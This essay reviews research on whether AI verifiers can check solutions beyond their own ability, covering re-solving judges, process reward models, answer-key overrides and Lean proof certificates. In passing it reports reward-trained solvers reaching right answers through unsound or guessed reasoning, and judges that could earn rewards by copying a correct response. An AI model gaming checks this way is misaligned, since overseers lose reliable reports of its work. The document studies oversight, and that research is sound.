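If the argument applies to real models, a model should grade badly on questions it answers wrongly. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 200 questions. Forty came from the mathematics and reasoning parts of MT-Bench, a widely used set of two-turn conversations, and 160 were new questions about business and finance. Six models answered every question, and three annotators labelled each of the 1,200 responses, marking a response wrong if any part of it was wrong. After ambiguous cases were removed, 1,036 labelled responses remained.

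Five of the six models then served as verifiers. In one task, the verifier was given a correct and an incorrect response to the same question and had to pick the more correct one. It did this under three conditions, with no reference solution, its own answer as the reference, or a human-written reference. The prompt described the reference as always correct, so grading against its own answer was close to re-solving, although the verifier could also read both responses in full.

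The table gives each verifier's agreement with the annotators as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. "Right" and "wrong" refer to the verifier's own answer to the question.

| Verifier | Right, no reference | Right, own answer | Right, human reference | Wrong, no reference | Wrong, own answer | Wrong, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
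| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

When GPT-4o graded against its own answer, its kappa was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on questions it had answered incorrectly. If guessing succeeds half the time, these figures correspond to choosing the correct response in about 93% and 58% of pairs. With no reference, its kappa on the questions it had answered incorrectly was somewhat higher, at 0.30, though the margins of error overlap. Every verifier tested benefited from having its own answer as a reference, but only on questions it had answered correctly.

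Agreement may also be lower because some questions are harder for anyone to grade, but this doesn't seem to be the main cause, since GPT-4o's kappa rose to 0.83 on the same questions when it had a good human reference. That figure is probably too high. The annotators used the same references and were told to grade as if they were correct, so part of the agreement comes from sharing an answer key.

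A good reference could also make up for a weaker verifier. When grading one response at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B with a human reference reached a kappa of 0.63, while the much larger GPT-4o reached 0.47 with no reference and 0.52 with its own answer. Qwen did not keep a clear lead on pairs of responses. Its F1, another accuracy score, was 0.85 with a human reference, between GPT-4o's 0.82 with no reference and 0.86 with its own answer.

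Whether the reference was correct mattered much more than who had written it. GPT-4o references that people had checked and found correct worked nearly as well as human ones. Wrong references made verifiers reject more correct responses, but unrelated references did not. The verifiers did not always follow their references. In one case, GPT-4o identified a confusion between annuities and individual retirement accounts in its reference and accepted a correct response anyway.

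Models write wrong references often enough for this to matter. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 of the original MT-Bench references, which GPT-4 had written, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 evaluated (−1)(3 − 0) as 3 instead of −3, so it calculated an area of 0 and wrote that the three points lie on a line. The correct area is 3, so a verifier that compared answers with this reference would reject every correct solution.

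All five verifiers date from 2024, and newer models presumably get more of these questions right. They would then grade badly on fewer questions, but that wouldn't by itself make them better at grading the questions they still get wrong.

### Verifiers that write their own references

Krumdick and colleagues chose which reference each verifier saw, but in *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues gave verifiers only the problem and a full solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. They used 15 models, each as both solver and verifier, and about 4,400 problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and everyday-language reasoning. They had each model try every problem 64 times to measure its solve rate, and used the average solve rate of all 15 models to measure the problem's difficulty.

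Verifiers accepted fewer correct solutions as problems got harder, as the ceiling argument predicts. Their ability to reject wrong solutions showed no clear trend with difficulty.

On a hard problem, a verifier can reject a correct solution even after accepting its steps. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, one of each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball to Alice's. What is the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents? When Bob draws, his bag holds six balls, two of them the same colour. The bags match only if he picks one of those two, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. Only 7.5% of the models' attempts reached this answer. One of them came from a small Qwen model, and GPT-4o checked it. GPT-4o accepted that two of the six possible draws were favourable, which gives 1/3, but then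 gave the answer as 1/5 and rejected the solution.

To see how often GPT-4o's false rejections involved a mistake in its own solution, Zhou and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, read GPT-4o's written verdicts alongside the correct answers. On hard problems, GPT-4.1-mini found such a mistake in 39.1% of false rejections. This figure includes more than full re-solving, because GPT-4.1-mini was told to count even partial or implicit solutions. These mistakes are clearly a major cause of false rejection, but GPT-4.1-mini found none in about 60% of the false rejections.

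A pure re-solving verifier would reject nearly everything on problems it cannot solve, but the tested verifiers often accepted wrong solutions from strong solvers. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. If 60% of solutions are correct and the verifier accepts all of the correct ones, then rejecting 68% of the wrong ones makes 82% of accepted solutions correct. Rejecting only 17% makes 64% correct, slightly more than the 60% with no check.

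Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that weak solvers make errors that a verifier can spot by reading the solution. In one problem, two people each choose one of the first six primes at random, and the solver must find the probability that their sum is even. Llama-3.1-8B correctly stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but later counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B caught the contradiction. Strong solvers more often make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

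A verifier that compared only final answers would not detect such contradictions, so the written working must have influenced these verifiers. Similarity between models may also contribute, since Qwen3-32B comes from the same family as its verifier, and Lu and colleagues found that verifiers more often accept wrong solutions from their own family. But nearly all the verifiers rejected wrong solutions less often when the solver was stronger, so similarity can't explain the whole decline.

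Sometimes a verifier identifies a student's key error and still gives too high a score. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares models' grades with experts' grades on mathematics written by people, describes two such cases. Being better at solving the problems would not have corrected those grades.

Better solvers generally make better verifiers, but how much better depends on the difficulty of the problem. Zhou and colleagues measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong solutions rejected. Always accepting, always rejecting and tossing a coin all give 0.5. On medium problems, which the models solved 40–50% of the time on average, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's own solve rate. On hard problems, which the models solved 10–30% of the time, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65 in mathematics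 and stayed flat in the other two subjects. In one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B had a solve rate of about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both scored about 0.7 as verifiers.

Limited solving ability can't fully account for this plateau. The balanced accuracy of a pure re-solving verifier is

[*q* + 1 − (1 − *q*)*m*] / 2

If a verifier's wrong answers match the solver's wrong answers 5% of the time, raising its solve rate from 40% to 60% should raise its balanced accuracy from 0.69 to 0.79. Qwen3-32B's balanced accuracy did not improve with the same increase. Either it did not fully use its solving ability when it verified, or its wrong answers matched the solvers' much more than 5% of the time. The best verifier solved more than half of these problems, so the experiment is better evidence about problems near the limit of a verifier's ability than about problems far beyond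 it.

The formula explains why verifiers did worse than chance on hard reasoning questions, many of which have three options. A re-solving verifier that always gets these questions wrong never accepts a correct answer. When the solver is wrong too, the verifier picks the other wrong option half the time and correctly rejects the solver's answer. Its balanced accuracy is (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25. With ten options, the wrong answers match one time in nine, and balanced accuracy rises to 0.44. Even if wrong answers never matched, it could not exceed 0.5.

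Being able to solve a problem does not guarantee good verification either. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved close to 100% of the easiest mathematics problems, but their balanced accuracy at verification differed by about 0.1. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model can know the right answer and still miss a subtle error in someone else's reasoning.

The models in the main experiment are from 2024 and 2025. In smaller tests, Zhou and colleagues found the same two basic patterns with a 235-billion-parameter model and with two models that reason at length before giving a verdict. Verifiers had more trouble recognising correct solutions to hard problems and rejecting wrong solutions from strong solvers. A larger verifier may therefore give an overseer little benefit where help is most needed. When strong solvers wrote the solutions, filtering them with either GPT-4o or the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B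 raised the share of correct ones by at most about 10 percentage points.

### Can the verifier get past the ceiling?

A verifier with a low solve rate cannot make up for it with more attempts, because it has no way to identify which attempt was right. In the worked example, a 2% solve rate gives it an 87% chance of finding the right answer at least once in 100 attempts. Suppose its wrong answers are spread evenly over 20 possibilities, which is one way to get a 5% match rate. Each wrong answer then turns up in 4.9% of attempts, more often than the right one. If the verifier accepts any answer it reached at least once, it accepts 87% of correct solutions and 99% of wrong ones, and 57% of the accepted answers are right, which is worse than not checking. Voting over the attempts also fails, because some wrong answer will nearly always get more votes than the right one.

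More computation helps if it lets the verifier solve problems it otherwise couldn't. Someone who doesn't know how to handle overlapping sets can still solve the counting problem by running a short program that tests each integer. If tools raise a verifier's solve rate from 2% to 50%, the reliability of accepted answers in the worked example rises from 38% to 97%. Longer reasoning can also help. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) finds that stronger models are more inclined to favour their own answers when those answers are wrong, and that reasoning at length before the verdict reduces this bias. Even with these methods, there will be problems the verifier can't solve, and a solver with the same tools and computing time will be able to solve harder problems too.

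The verifier could also read the solution before solving the problem. A good solution may contain the one idea the verifier was missing, such as the fact that Bob has to draw one of two matching balls. But the verifier's answer is then no longer independent, and it may match the solver's because the verifier repeated the solver's mistake. Suppose reading the solution leads the verifier to adopt the solver's answer 80% of the time, whether or not it is right, and that the verifier otherwise solves the problem as before. It now accepts 80% of correct solutions, up from 2%, but it also accepts 81% of wrong ones. Just under 60% of the accepted answers are right, about the same as with no verifier. Reading helps only if correct reasoning persuades the verifier more often than incorrect reasoning does, which requires some ability to judge the steps.

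For some problems, the verifier can test an answer without finding it. Zhou and colleagues mention factoring and dual certificates. Finding two factors of 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can check them by multiplying 89 by 97. A dual certificate proves that a proposed solution to an optimisation problem is the best possible. For example, suppose the task is to make *x* + *y* as large as possible while 2*x* + *y* is at most 4 and *x* + 2*y* is at most 5. The solver proposes *x* = 1 and *y* = 2, for a total of 3. Substitution shows that both limits hold, but not that 3 is the maximum. If the solver also adds the two limits to get 3*x* + 3*y* ≤ 9, the verifier can confirm that *x* + *y* never exceeds 3 without searching for the best answer itself. The ability ceiling does not apply to this kind of check, but many problems, including the counting problem, have no such test.

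A person can also supply the reference solution. Krumdick and colleagues' results suggest this works very well, but it is expensive and requires expertise. Each business and finance question took about an hour to create, and reviewers checked every reference at least twice. A model could write the reference for a person to approve, which would save some of that work, but the person would then have to verify a solution, which was the original task. If no available person can solve the problem, approval by re-solving fails for the same reason as before.

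References can also be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a study of short factual answers, finds that models grading from a reference alone give low scores to correct answers that the reference leaves out. Averaging several graders' scores does not remove the error, because they all use the same incomplete reference.

An overseer might accept that the verifier is unreliable and try to correct for its errors statistically. The overseer would collect its verdicts on many solutions, have people label a small sample, and use the labels to adjust the estimate of the solver's accuracy. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the verifier is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. An overseer who would otherwise need 1,000 labels for a given precision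 would still need at least 500. People would still have to be able to judge the solutions in the sample, and the resulting estimate of the solver's average accuracy would not establish whether any particular solution is correct.

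## What model verifiers do when asked to check reasoning

A model told to check each step may solve the problem instead, and a model told to solve the problem first may copy the solution it is grading. An overseer therefore cannot tell from the instructions which strategy a model is using, and has to run experiments to find out.

### Judges that repeat the mistake they are grading

In an early study of language models as judges, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers. GPT-4 misgraded answers to elementary math problems that it could solve when asked separately, because those answers misled it.

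The researchers tested two ways to make GPT-4 less likely to call wrong answers correct. Two weak models each answered ten mathematics questions, and GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 20 judgements. With the default prompt, it called a wrong answer correct in 14 of the 20. This fell to 6 when the prompt told it to answer the question independently before grading. It fell to 3 when GPT-4 first answered the question without seeing the pair and the researchers then included that answer in the grading prompt as a reference.

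The second version looks like re-solving, but in many cases GPT-4's supposedly independent solution contained exactly the same mistake as the answer it was grading. The procedure itself creates this shared error, and the third version prevents it. Twenty judgements are too few to show that 3 failures is better than 6, and GPT-4 is long out of date, but it is easy to withhold the proposed solution from a re-solving verifier.

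### Choosing the strategy on purpose

Sun and colleagues also noticed that judges go wrong on questions they can solve. They gave judges pairs of responses and defined the *solve-to-judge gap* as

gap = P(wrong verdict given that the judge can solve the question)

In their survey of models, the gap ranged from about 15% to 35%. It was 37.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, the model they later trained. Guessing would give 50%, so being able to solve the question did little to help this model judge answers.

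In one of their examples, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of *y* = 3*f*(2*x*) + 1, and the problem is to find the coordinate sum of a point that must lie on *y* = *f*(*x*). Substituting *x* = 4 gives *f*(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B got this answer when it solved the problem itself. As a judge, it then praised a response that had halved the 4 to get (2, 2) and a sum of 4, and marked down the response that had reached 10.

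Their method, Solve-to-Judge, makes the judge write its own solution before the verdict and rewards both:

*R* = *R*(solve) + *R*(judge)

Each term is 0.5 for success and 0 for failure. If the question has a known answer, a program checks the judge's solution against it. For open tasks such as creative writing, a separate model scores the judge's attempt and both responses. The judge earns the solving reward if its attempt scores closer to the better response than to the worse one. Sun and colleagues trained versions of the judge with one or both terms. The accuracy column covers pairs of responses to questions with checkable answers.

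| Training reward | Judging accuracy | Solve-to-judge gap |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.7% | 37.3% |
| Solving only | 53.4% | 44.5% |
| Verdict only | 62.5% | 30.4% |
| Both | 65.5% | 21.1% |

Rewarding only the solution made the judge worse than no training at all. Adding the solving reward to the verdict reward helped, but the combined reward does not measure whether the verdict depends on the judge's solution. The judge also sees both responses while it solves the problem, so it can earn the full reward by copying the correct one.

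In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) wanted a verifier that examines the reasoning. In one of their baseline prompts, they tell the model to inspect the solution step by step, to re-derive at most a trivial detail, and not to write a full new solution when the given reasoning is wrong or incomplete. They also tell it to use an "Expected Answer" to find errors, but the template has slots only for the problem and the solution. To follow that instruction, the model would have to work out the expected answer itself, which the rest of the prompt discourages.

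Zhang, Fu and colleagues' own system has two roles. A forward agent lists the checks to make and works from the premises to the conclusion. A backward agent starts from the conclusion and checks whether it meets the problem's conditions, which is close to substituting an answer back into the problem. Both can run short Python programs. The researchers then train one model to play both roles, with a reward of +1 when its final verdict is right and −1 when it is wrong. A verifier that computed the answer in Python and compared it with the solver's would get the same +1 for a correct verdict as one that checked every step.

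The trained verifier chose better solutions. Given 128 candidate solutions to each of 500 competition problems, it picked one with the right answer 79.0% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the untrained model. Without Python it scored 77.4%, so most of the improvement did not depend on running code. However, these scores measure only final answers, and either re-solving or step-by-step checking could have produced them.

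In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models to label each step of a solution. Some instead tried to solve the problem from scratch and never gave a usable verdict. Changing a few words of the prompt could also move a verifier's F1 score by 3 to 4 points. Fine-tuning on 1,000 written checks, all with step verdicts that matched human labels, mostly eliminated these failures. The smallest model gained more than 70 F1 points, probably in large part because it learned to finish the task.

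### Right answers with faulty steps

To tell the two strategies apart, researchers need solutions on which re-solving and step-by-step checking give different verdicts. Solution A to the counting problem is an example because its answer is right but its second step is wrong.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected such cases on a large scale in *ProcessBench*. They had twelve open models solve problems from four mathematics sets, ranging from grade-school exercises (GSM8K) to olympiad problems (Omni-MATH). The final benchmark has 3,400 solutions, half of which have the right final answer. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first wrong step in each solution, or that there was none. The team discarded about 30% of solutions because no three of five experts agreed on a verdict.

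The last column below, calculated from their counts, shows the share of all flawed solutions that a re-solving verifier would accept even if it knew every correct answer.

| Problem set | Right-answer solutions with a wrong step | Flawed solutions that perfect re-solving accepts |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | 3% |
| MATH | 94 of 500 (18.8%) | 16% |
| OlympiadBench | 161 of 500 (32.2%) | 24% |
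| Omni-MATH | 259 of 500 (51.8%) | 34% |

On the hardest set in ProcessBench, more than half of the solutions with right answers contained a wrong step. Yet a verifier that re-solved every problem correctly and compared only final answers would still give the correct accept-or-reject verdict on 2,879 of the benchmark's 3,400 solutions, or 85%. An overall accuracy of about 85% is therefore weak evidence that a verifier checks reasoning. To address this, ProcessBench requires the verifier to name the first wrong step.

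The experts had a similar difficulty. They only had to find errors, but they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve the problem, which made them slower and less accurate. The team therefore gave them reference solutions but still told them to inspect every step. The experts may have based some labels as much on comparison with the reference as on checking the steps.

The solvers in ProcessBench date from 2024 and had little training in long reasoning. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied two stronger solvers, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which their developers had trained with rewards for correct final answers. On 146 competition problems, the models gave the right answer 117 times (80.1%). Mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning sound in only 58 cases, which is 39.7% of all solutions and 49.6% of those with right answers.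 All 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems came from unsound reasoning.

Those rates depend on how strict the graders are. Guo and colleagues counted a solution as flawed if the solver tried some examples, spotted a pattern and stated the answer without proving it. This kind of guessing was the main error in 34% of the flawed solutions. In Yeadon and colleagues' physics study, only about a tenth of solutions had a right answer but a false step.

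Guo and colleagues also tested different ways of asking for a check. Their plain prompt gave the verifier the whole solution and requested a step-by-step analysis "explaining how the proof correctly solves the problem", which presupposes that the proof is correct. Their own method, ParaStepVerifier, makes a separate request for each step and lists types of error to look for, such as circular reasoning. The table shows the effect of each change separately, using F1 scores (in percent) for identifying flawed solutions.

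| Verifier | Plain prompt | Separate steps | Error list | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9 | 57.6 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| o1-mini | 60.8 | 68.6 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8 | 71.6 | 77.1 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9 | 73.7 | 82.8 | 83.4 |

The error list helped three of the four models more than splitting the solution into steps did. All four were asked for step-by-step analysis from the start, so the difference comes from how they responded to that request.

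Part of the improvement in the scores could come from greater strictness. Of the 146 solutions to problems with a final answer, 88 were flawed but only 29 had a wrong answer. Perfect re-solving would catch only those 29, for an F1 of 50%, while a verifier that rejected every solution would score 75%. These baselines are only a rough guide because the table also covers 58 proofs. Scores for right-answer solutions alone would be more informative.

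### Step scorers that lean on the final answer

Process reward models are designed to check solutions step by step, but Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that many had drifted toward scoring the final answer. Developers usually compared these models by having them choose the best of several solutions and counting how often the chosen answer was right. A model can do well on that test without finding any wrong steps.

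The study trained scorers on different kinds of step label and ranked them in two ways. A scorer trained on automatically generated labels chose a right answer from eight candidates 65.9% of the time, slightly more often than one trained on human labels, at 64.9%. At finding the first wrong step in ProcessBench, it was much worse, with an F1 of 40.1 against 56.5. A developer who looked only at answers would have picked the poorer step checker. (Neither beat a simple majority vote, at 66.2%.)

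Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also looked at which step received the lowest score. That score largely determines the solution's overall score, whether one multiplies the step scores or takes the minimum. With four published scorers, the lowest score fell on the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. If it were equally likely to fall on any step, it would fall on the final one less than 20% of the time in solutions of six or eight steps.

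That pattern is suggestive, but at least one of the four has another explanation. Math-Shepherd learned from labels that estimate whether a step will lead to the right answer, so its scores predict the outcome by design, which is easiest at the end. The pattern therefore does not show that choosing scorers by their answers caused a drift.

ProcessBench allows a more direct test. A scorer that leans on the final answer should find a wrong step more often when the answer is also wrong. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues give the detection rates for all flawed solutions and for those with right answers, and the rates for wrong answers follow by subtraction:

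| Step scorer | MATH, answer wrong | MATH, answer right | Omni-MATH, answer wrong | Omni-MATH, answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 19% | 13% | 14% | 15% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 47% | 27% | 14% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 48% | 50% | 31% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 74% | 77% | 65% | 65% |

Skywork's scorer fits the criticism on the MATH problems, where it found 47% of first errors when the final answer was wrong and 27% when it was right. Errors that leave the answer intact may also be subtler, which would explain some of the drop. The two Qwen scorers in the table show no such dependence on the final answer. The first is named after PRM800K, the set of human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. The second was trained only on examples where automatic labels and a model judge agreed about where the error was.

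On Omni-MATH, even the Skywork and Math-Shepherd scorers were about equally bad at locating errors whether the final answer was right or wrong, so relying on the answer cannot be their main problem on this set. Solutions there have about eight steps, so picking one at random would find the error roughly one time in eight, and these two scorers did hardly better. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) offers a different reason for low detection rates. Correct steps can outnumber wrong ones in the training data, even within solutions that fail, and scorers trained on such data tend to reward steps that are fluent and locally plausible, which is neither re-solving the problem nor checking each step.

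### Judges that override the answer key

An overseer can try to stop the verifier from choosing its own strategy by giving it an answer key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the key. They replaced the reference answers to factual questions from four datasets with false ones. They then gave 13 judges one-sentence responses that matched either the true answer or the false reference. The judges were told to grade by the reference, which meant accepting the responses that matched it and rejecting the true ones.

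Many verifiers became much less accurate when their reference answers were replaced with random answers of the same type. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. GPT-5's fell only slightly, from 97.6% to 95.3%. Accuracy fell to 85.2% for a version of Qwen3-30B that reasons at length before answering, and to 49.3% for the ordinary version.

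A judge can score near 50% without guessing. Half of the responses contradicted the reference and the other half contradicted the truth, so a judge that accepted only responses consistent with both would reject everything and be marked right half the time. The largest losses did come from rejecting responses that matched the false reference. Those rejections alone could not bring accuracy below 50%, so Llama, at 36.2%, must also have accepted more than a quarter of the true responses, even though they contradicted the reference in its prompt.

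To test whether the task itself confused the judges, Lee and colleagues used a judge's own wrong answer as the false reference. Accuracy was almost the same as with the original reference, so the judges could follow the procedure when the reference matched their own answer. Encouragingly, they could also follow it when grading by the original reference, which contradicted their answer on these questions. Those wrong answers were presumably easier to override than the textbook facts in SciQ.

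Prompting helped only in part. A firmer instruction reduced GPT-4o's loss on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason before giving a verdict increased the loss to 66.2 points, although it reduced the loss somewhat when the false references were plausible. A judge that reasons first can work out its own answer and then use that instead of the reference it was given.

Krumdick and colleagues found that overriding a faulty key can be useful, and every swapped reference in this experiment was false. But an overseer who supplies a key has usually decided to trust it over the judge. The responses in this study contained no worked steps, so it shows judges re-solving from memory instead of matching answers. It did not test how they would handle a written argument.

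### What would show that a verifier reads the steps

To show that it checks the steps and not just the final answer, a verifier has to reject a solution that has a right answer but a known wrong step, and reject it at that step. It also has to accept sound solutions, or it may just be rejecting everything.

Some ProcessBench results meet this standard, because comparing final answers could not produce them. According to Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-mini found the first wrong step in 74.8% of the 759 flawed Omni-MATH solutions, or about 568. Only 500 of the 759 have wrong answers, so o1-mini must have located the error in at least 68 solutions with right answers. It also accepted 91.7% of the solutions that had no errors. On the same set, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B found the first error in 65% of the flawed solutions with right answers and accepted 79% of the error-free solutions.

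Changing the reasoning while keeping the answer fixed tests whether the reasoning causally affects a verifier's verdict. In Zhang and Wu's experiment, which used questions that require combining several facts, verifiers judged whether a written rationale supported an answer. The rationale affected the verdicts of all three verifiers. Swapping a name in it changed the main verifier's verdict in 39.5% of cases, and inserting a conflict with the answer did so in 34.9%. Acceptable paraphrases never changed that verifier's verdict. Corrupted rationales changed a Qwen verifier's verdict in 75–77% of cases and a Claude verifier's in 28%.

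An audit of 42 valid corruptions found 13 in which the answer was still correct but the verifier withdrew its support because of the rationale. These 13 cases most clearly distinguish reading the rationale from re-solving the problem. The others are less clear because the corruption sometimes also made the answer wrong. The verifier had explicit instructions to judge support, so the results may not apply to one that has to decide whether an answer is true.

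Solve-to-Judge, AgentV-RL and the 2023 GPT-4 experiment do not meet the standard because they measure whether verdicts or chosen answers are right, and a verifier can get those right either by re-solving the problem or by checking the steps. Guo and colleagues have suitable solutions with expert labels, but their F1 scores combine solutions that reach the right answer with solutions that don't.

A verifier that can solve the problem may locate the wrong step by writing its own full solution and comparing the two line by line. On Solution A, it would count 33 multiples of 3, find that the solution has 34, and correctly reject step 2. It would pass every test described here and still depend on being able to solve the problem. To rule this out, the test has to use problems that the verifier cannot solve.

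## How checking steps can certify work the verifier could not produce

Remove two diagonally opposite corner squares from a chessboard. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover the remaining 62? Someone could try arrangements for days, and the failures would prove nothing. A short argument settles the matter:

1. Every domino covers one black square and one white square.
2. So 31 dominoes cover 31 black squares and 31 white squares.
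3. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour.
4. So the remaining board has 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other.
5. So 31 dominoes cannot cover it.

Nearly everyone can check these five lines, including many people who would never think of counting colours. If the premises are true, and each step is true whenever everything before it is true, then the last line is true. This holds no matter who found the steps, even if the solver guessed them, copied them or hoped to deceive the verifier.

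Solving is harder than checking because the solver has to choose among many valid steps, most of which don't lead to a solution. If a proof takes 50 steps and the solver has ten plausible moves at each one, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences. A verifier who receives one of these sequences checks 50 steps.

Smaller steps let a verifier check work further beyond its own ability. If the solver had written only line 5, the verifier would have had to come up with the colouring argument itself to check it, which amounts to solving the problem.

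### From single steps to whole solutions

Balcan and colleagues define a verifier that judges each step from the problem and the earlier steps, and they work out what a solver can gain from it. They assume that this information is always enough to judge the step, and that at least one candidate verifier agrees about every step with an expert, who has to judge steps but doesn't have to find them.

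Suppose a solver has a 10% chance of proposing a correct next step whenever the steps so far are correct. Its chance of writing a correct 50-step solution in one attempt may be as low as 1 in 10⁵⁰. If a perfect verifier checks each proposed step and the solver retries until one passes, the solver needs ten proposals per step on average, or about 500 in total. If it can make up to 81 proposals per step, its chance of getting stuck anywhere in the 50 steps is below 1%.

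A real verifier has to learn from the expert's answers and will make mistakes. Balcan and colleagues prove that the solver and learned verifier together can form a system that outputs either a full solution or "I don't know". With high probability over the training process,

P(wrong solution) ≤ ε_s

P("I don't know") ≤ (1 − γ) + ε_c + ε_s + δ

Here γ is the share of problems on which the solver has the required chance at every step, and δ is a small allowance for bad luck. The term ε_s comes from the limit on the verifier's false acceptances, and ε_c from the limit on its false rejections. Both kinds of error therefore lose answers, and false acceptances also produce wrong ones. The result extends to several solvers that are good at different kinds of step, which can together solve problems that none could solve alone.

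A learner that must never accept a wrong step may have to reject many correct ones. For some sets of *n* candidate verifiers, it can be forced into *n* − 1 false rejections before it finds the right verifier. A learner that may make both kinds of error needs to make at most log₂ *n* mistakes. With 1,024 candidates, the first learner can be forced into 1,023 mistakes, while the second needs to make at most 10.

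The guarantee also requires that the solver can extend every correct partial solution to a complete one. A true but useless step could break this condition, so the expert has to reject steps that make no progress, which may take more insight into the solution than judging whether a step follows. If each problem has only a few correct solutions, stored copies of them can replace the expert during training, but somebody must already have solved the training problems.

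### A checker that finds no proofs

Proof checkers fully separate finding a proof from checking it. Lean includes tools that search for proofs, but a small program called the *kernel* checks whatever they find. The kernel does no searching and has no mathematical insight, yet it can check a proof of any depth, given enough time and memory.

The Lean kernel therefore doesn't have to improve when solvers do. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines several sessions of a language model. It proved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set drawn from undergraduate competitions, while an earlier system, Seed-Prover 1.5, had proved 581. On Lean-Eval, a research-level set, the new system proved 251 of 304 theorems, compared with 112 for the underlying model, GPT-5.6. The kernel checked all of these proofs, including the ones that earlier systems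 could not find.

A much harder case is the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved it. Waves can focus very sharply at one instant, and the conjecture limits how strong the focusing can be when averaged over time. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and implies two other famous conjectures, Kakeya and Stein's restriction conjecture. According to Yang Liang's report for the Chinese outlet DoNews (2026), the proof depends on a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation.

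OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October, had a Lean version the next day, and later published both. Lean's kernel only had to check the inferences, whereas a verifier that re-solves problems would have had to prove a conjecture that had been open for 35 years.

### What people still have to check

The kernel verifies that a proof proves the statement written in Lean, but a person has to confirm that this statement is the intended conjecture. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an account of an earlier OpenAI release by the software company noze, describes the result of a mistake here as "a theorem that is true and off target".

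The local smoothing conjecture states that a single constant limits the focusing of every wave, relative to the wave's initial size. Putting a few words of the formal statement in a different order could give each wave its own constant. That version would be nearly trivial, and Lean would accept a proof of it too. The reader therefore has to check the word order, the range of dimensions, the measure of size and every definition on which the statement depends.

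Reading the formal statement can be far less work than reading the proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 199-page OpenAI paper on the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The paper's formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematics library, which leaves little room for tricks. But somebody still has to read those lines. The paper was part of a release covering 372 open problems, 42% of which came with complete Lean certificates. Four days after the release, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

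A certificate may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on four-dimensional spaces that have the topology of a sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, while the papers also claim that there are infinitely many. One example is enough to refute the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but the certificate does not support the claim that there are infinitely many.

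Even a faithful translation can miss what people care about. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a prize question about the equations of fluid flow, relies on an outside force. Scientific American reports that this solves the problem as written, but that many experts imagine the problem without such a force. The method may not extend to that version, and a proof checker could not have settled which version mattered.

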